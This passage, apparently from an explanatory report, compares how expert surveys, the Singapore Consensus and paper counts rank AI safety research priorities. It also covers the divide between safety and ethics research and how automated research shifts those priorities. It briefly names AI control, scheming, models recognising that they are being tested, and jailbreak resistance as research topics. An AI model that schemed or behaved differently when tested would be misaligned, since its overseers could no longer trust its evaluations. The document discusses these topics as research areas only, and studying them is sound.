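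| 76 | Theory of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Six of the top ten areas involve testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the bottom three are all in the general theory of deep learning. This broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order. Forecasting new capabilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have come sixth. One respondent worried that such forecasts would help people build more capable models. The scaling laws that OpenAI's safety team published in 2020 have the same drawback. Support for monitoring agents is firmer because nine people rated it and largely agreed.

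The order also depends on the budget. Controlling access to models ties for third place on importance alone but comes 44th overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Six of the ten areas with the widest gap between importance and tractability are about security, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund such work through larger programmes lasting several years. A government planning a programme of that size would do better to start from the importance scores.

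Averages can also hide disagreement, which O'Brien and colleagues measured by variance, the average squared distance between the ratings and their mean. For research on detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated, the variance was 0.29, so a typical rating was about half a point from the mean. For building systems that people can verify, which 12 people rated, it was 2.80, a typical distance of about 1.7 points. On a five-point scale, that means some raters thought very highly of the idea and others thought very little of it. This area has the same promise score as controlling access to models, 13.06, but a funder should read the two scores differently. Respondents agreed that access control was important and hard to improve cheaply, but they disagreed about verification, which may be an excellent or a poor investment depending on which experts are right.

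Respondents were similarly divided over analysing features and circuits, but agreed on the value of validating and applying interpretability methods. Google DeepMind's team announced much the same preference nine months after the survey closed. The methods that Christiano hoped would follow RLHF ranked lower, with debate 32nd and recursive reward modelling 63rd.

Respondents may have favoured their own subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous. Some results are reassuring. For example, applying control theory to AI safety ranked 72nd, even though 11 people who said they knew its category rated its importance. O'Brien and colleagues also found that 52 of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable, which they call a strong signal for funders. This result is less reassuring, because people who choose to work in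 a field usually already think the work is worth doing.

A more basic problem is that different people rated different areas. If specialists in biological weapons score generously and mathematicians score strictly, biology will rank higher for that reason alone. Organisers could correct for this by having every respondent also rate the same few areas.

### How the Singapore Consensus reached agreement

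*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities that experts negotiated without scoring them. A committee of eight, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted the first edition by combining the International AI Safety Report with about a dozen research agendas from companies, governments and academics. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several governments' AI safety institutes. The writers revised the text over several rounds of comments, keeping to points most participants agreed on.

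The first edition of the Singapore Consensus sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment covers measuring how likely and how serious a harm is. Development covers designing systems that do what people want and checking that they do. Control covers watching a system after its release and stepping in when something goes wrong. The document does not cover policy research, though Tegmark and colleagues stress that technical work alone will not make AI safe.

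The Singapore Consensus also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing what they learn. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information because a crash is bad for both. Mutual interest gives funders another reason to support a subject, one that the IAPS survey did not ask about. For example, a method for verifying that a company has kept a promise may be worth more if American and Chinese laboratories will both use it.

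Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, present the results of a second meeting, held a year later. The main differences are these:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
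| AI agents | Part of the general list | Also a companion report with ten principles for managing their risks |
| Advice by policy area | None | Priorities under seven headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety |

Societal resilience means preparing society for failures and attacks that nobody prevents, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. In 2025 it was the last part of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing misuse had shown prevention was not enough. They also give more attention to tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and to models whose weights anyone can download, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Another new concern is that companies now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so people may struggle to check the supervision.

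Most of these changes respond to things that had already happened, such as automated cyberattacks and a sharp rise in sexual images made without consent. A yearly list can keep up with events, but it is less likely to identify a problem before it causes harm.

### What a consensus can and cannot rank

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition does not rank research directions, and the 2026 edition does not either. Under each of its seven policy headings, Casper and Mindermann name several directions that experts consider most urgent, in no order of merit. A funder with $10 million cannot tell from the list whether to pay for DNA screening or for tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

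The way the writers reached agreement makes it hard to rank subjects, because people usually accept adding someone else's subject more readily than seeing their own placed below it. Casper and Mindermann say they are encouraged by how far experts agree on priorities, but some of that agreement comes from a procedure designed to find it. Both editions, for example, have a section on verifying that systems meet their specifications, although building verifiable systems was the subject on which the IAPS respondents disagreed most.

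The consensus is better evidence of what rivals are prepared to support. If researchers in Beijing and San Francisco both endorse a common way of reporting AI incidents, a government can fund work on it with less fear of helping a competitor. But the contributors took part as individuals, so their employers did not commit to anything.

Casper and Mindermann also identify problems for which research is not the main need. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they write that the science is fairly mature and the difficulty is getting companies to adopt common safeguards that users cannot easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The IAPS scores cannot reflect this difficulty with adoption, because respondents were told to assume, when rating importance, that somebody would put the solutions into practice.

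### What safety researchers publish

Published research looks quite different from these lists of priorities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract and classified 2,182 as safety research, which the study defines as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

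The mix of subjects changed as the field grew. Interpretability and other work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%.

The number of papers on interpretability and understanding grew from 19 in 2020 to about 417, and the number on agent foundations went from six to about eight. Their percentages fell because the whole field became nearly 40 times larger, not because researchers were abandoning interpretability and theory. The 2020 percentages are also based on only 34 papers, so each paper counts for almost three percentage points.

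Over the six years, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave well made up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Yet testing for dangerous capabilities and scheming came near the top of the IAPS ranking.

This gap does not show that researchers are ignoring the experts. IAPS asked its respondents where extra money would help, and extra money often helps most where little work exists. Companies and government institutes also do much of the testing for dangerous capabilities, and they often publish it in their own reports. Silva and Oduro left out such reports, along with preprints, journals and workshops. They gave each paper a single main subject, so they could have counted a paper on getting a model to reveal how to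 make a pathogen only as red-teaming.

A count of papers can miss a lot of work. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical safety work, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in companies, work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training. Many of them improve products and may never submit a paper to a conference. A paper count is a better measure of what academic reviewers accept than of where the people and money are.

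### Who decides what counts as a safety problem

All these lists depend on whom the organisers ask and what they ask. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Their favourite research directions were mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside and governance. But everyone in the sample already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many interviewees criticised, was available.

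*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to judge 24 risks instead of areas of research. It used the Delphi method, which MIT Sloan describes as gathering judgements over several rounds to find out where experts agree and disagree. The experts estimated that, even if organisations took practical, affordable precautions, the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 would be above 10% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, for environmental harm, for inequality and unemployment, and for the concentration of power. Environmental harm and unemployment are missing from the IAPS ranking because IAPS asked only about technical work on models and their immediate surroundings.

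Fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy are missing for a different reason. The IAPS survey included 20 areas under these four headings, but none received enough ratings to be scored. O'Brien and colleagues had invited similar numbers of specialists in each category, but they suggest that the many machine-learning academics who responded may have favoured subjects popular in their own discipline. Readers could easily mistake these missing scores for low ones, but a biased medical algorithm used on millions of patients could plausibly cause more than 100 deaths, which would meet the survey's definition of severe harm.

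Silva and Oduro offer a more fundamental explanation for such gaps, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. She argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as representing all of humanity. Silva and Oduro think AI safety inherits this habit by treating harm that might reach everyone, including the powerful, as catastrophe, and harm to Black people as bias, which it leaves to another field. They cite the safety policies of leading AI companies, most of which set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for racial discrimination.

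They set out in advance which results would contradict this argument and found none of them. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. In the most telling cases, studies found that safety measures themselves, either filters for toxic language or training meant to align a model, harmed speakers of African American English, but their authors presented this as a question of ethics.

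Some of this result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the language models to class most work on social bias as ethics, so a paper about racial bias had little chance of counting as safety. They acknowledge this, and they also checked the papers' wording regardless of class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm. This is good evidence of a division of labour between two fields, but much weaker evidence about why it arose, since a count of abstracts can't test a theory about the history of Western thought.

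People who prefer a narrow definition of safety can reply that catastrophic risks are neglected elsewhere, and Silva and Oduro's own figures support them. Ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by almost two to one, and 1,778 of the ethics papers were about fairness and discrimination, compared with the 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. If one more researcher does most good where few others work, those four topics seem the better choice. But the same reasoning also supports the critics, because only 77 of the 69,290 papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Research on harm to these communities is therefore scarce too, even though research on fairness in general is not.

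AI safety and AI ethics researchers also mostly collaborate within their own fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 17% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random.

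Other figures in the study make the divide look less severe. About half of the authors with at least two papers used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration would appear in any network with a few prolific authors. The size of the divide also depends on the definition of safety. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety also counted as safety under Silva and Oduro's classification, mainly because Roytburg and Miller included general research on reliability.

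Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the fields apart. Ethics researchers complain that speculation about distant disasters draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller do not take sides, but suggest joint projects, such as a benchmark that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Such a benchmark would reveal whether a safety filter works by silencing a particular group of users, but it would not help a funder divide money between work against discrimination and work against biological weapons. That decision depends on how people weigh definite harm to some people against possible harm to everyone.

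### How automated research changes the priorities

The IAPS respondents judged what $10 million would buy in early 2025, when people did nearly all the research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has since reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including ones that would take an experienced scientist several days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents already produce more than three days' worth of research for every day a human researcher works.

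AI agents increase tractability more in some areas of research than in others. If they speed up a project's stages unevenly, the slower stages, such as checking the results, increasingly determine how long the project takes.

Suppose a safety project takes 100 days, with 60 spent running experiments and 40 checking that the results mean what they seem to mean. If AI agents run the experiments four times as fast, the experiments take 15 days and the project takes 55. Making the experiments instantaneous would then save only 15 more days, while halving the time spent on checking would save 20, so the better investment would shift from speeding up experiments to speeding up checking.

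On this reasoning, human researchers should move towards work that agents do badly or that people cannot safely leave to them, such as deciding what to test and judging whether a safety result is real. Areas where a computer can check the answer may need fewer people than they did in 2025, even if they are just as important. Agents also speed up capabilities research, and may speed it up more, because a higher score on a coding test is easier to verify than the absence of a hidden goal. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that governments encourage the use of AI specifically for safety research, a form of differential progress.

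Automation also creates research topics that earlier lists hardly covered. IAPS dropped 29 areas for lack of ratings, including tests of how well AI can do AI research. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann's priorities for preventing a loss of control included ways to measure this automation and to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks research priorities alone will not be enough. Kahn reports that Pachocki has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

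### Whether rankings move money or people

There is little evidence so far that these lists have changed what anyone funds or studies. IAPS cited its survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research, which guides federal spending, but the advice is not known to have affected that spending.

Funders had already chosen some of the subjects that ranked highly. O'Brien and colleagues mention a $40 million call for proposals from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It covered 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, and closed in April 2025, a month before IAPS published its ranking. The ranking therefore cannot have caused the foundation's choices. Funding may have influenced the ranking, if experts tend to think well of subjects that have money and active researchers.

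Researchers seem to have responded more to new technology than to any list of priorities. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, before IAPS or the Singapore meeting had published its list. They link the growth of red-teaming to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack. Most papers in their 2025 figures were probably under way before the two lists appeared, so those figures can't show whether the lists had any effect. Casper and Mindermann still wrote in 2026 that investment in capabilities was outpacing work on safety, though the gap might have been wider without the first edition.

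A fairer test could use the cutoff in IAPS's separate table of the 15 most promising areas. Control mechanisms for untrusted models made the table in 15th place, while research on transparency and communication between AI agents missed it in 16th with the same score, 17.00. The test would compare grants and new papers in the five areas just above the cutoff with those in the five just below it, before and after May 2025. If both groups grew at the same rate before then and the areas above the cutoff grew faster afterwards, the table would be a likely reason.
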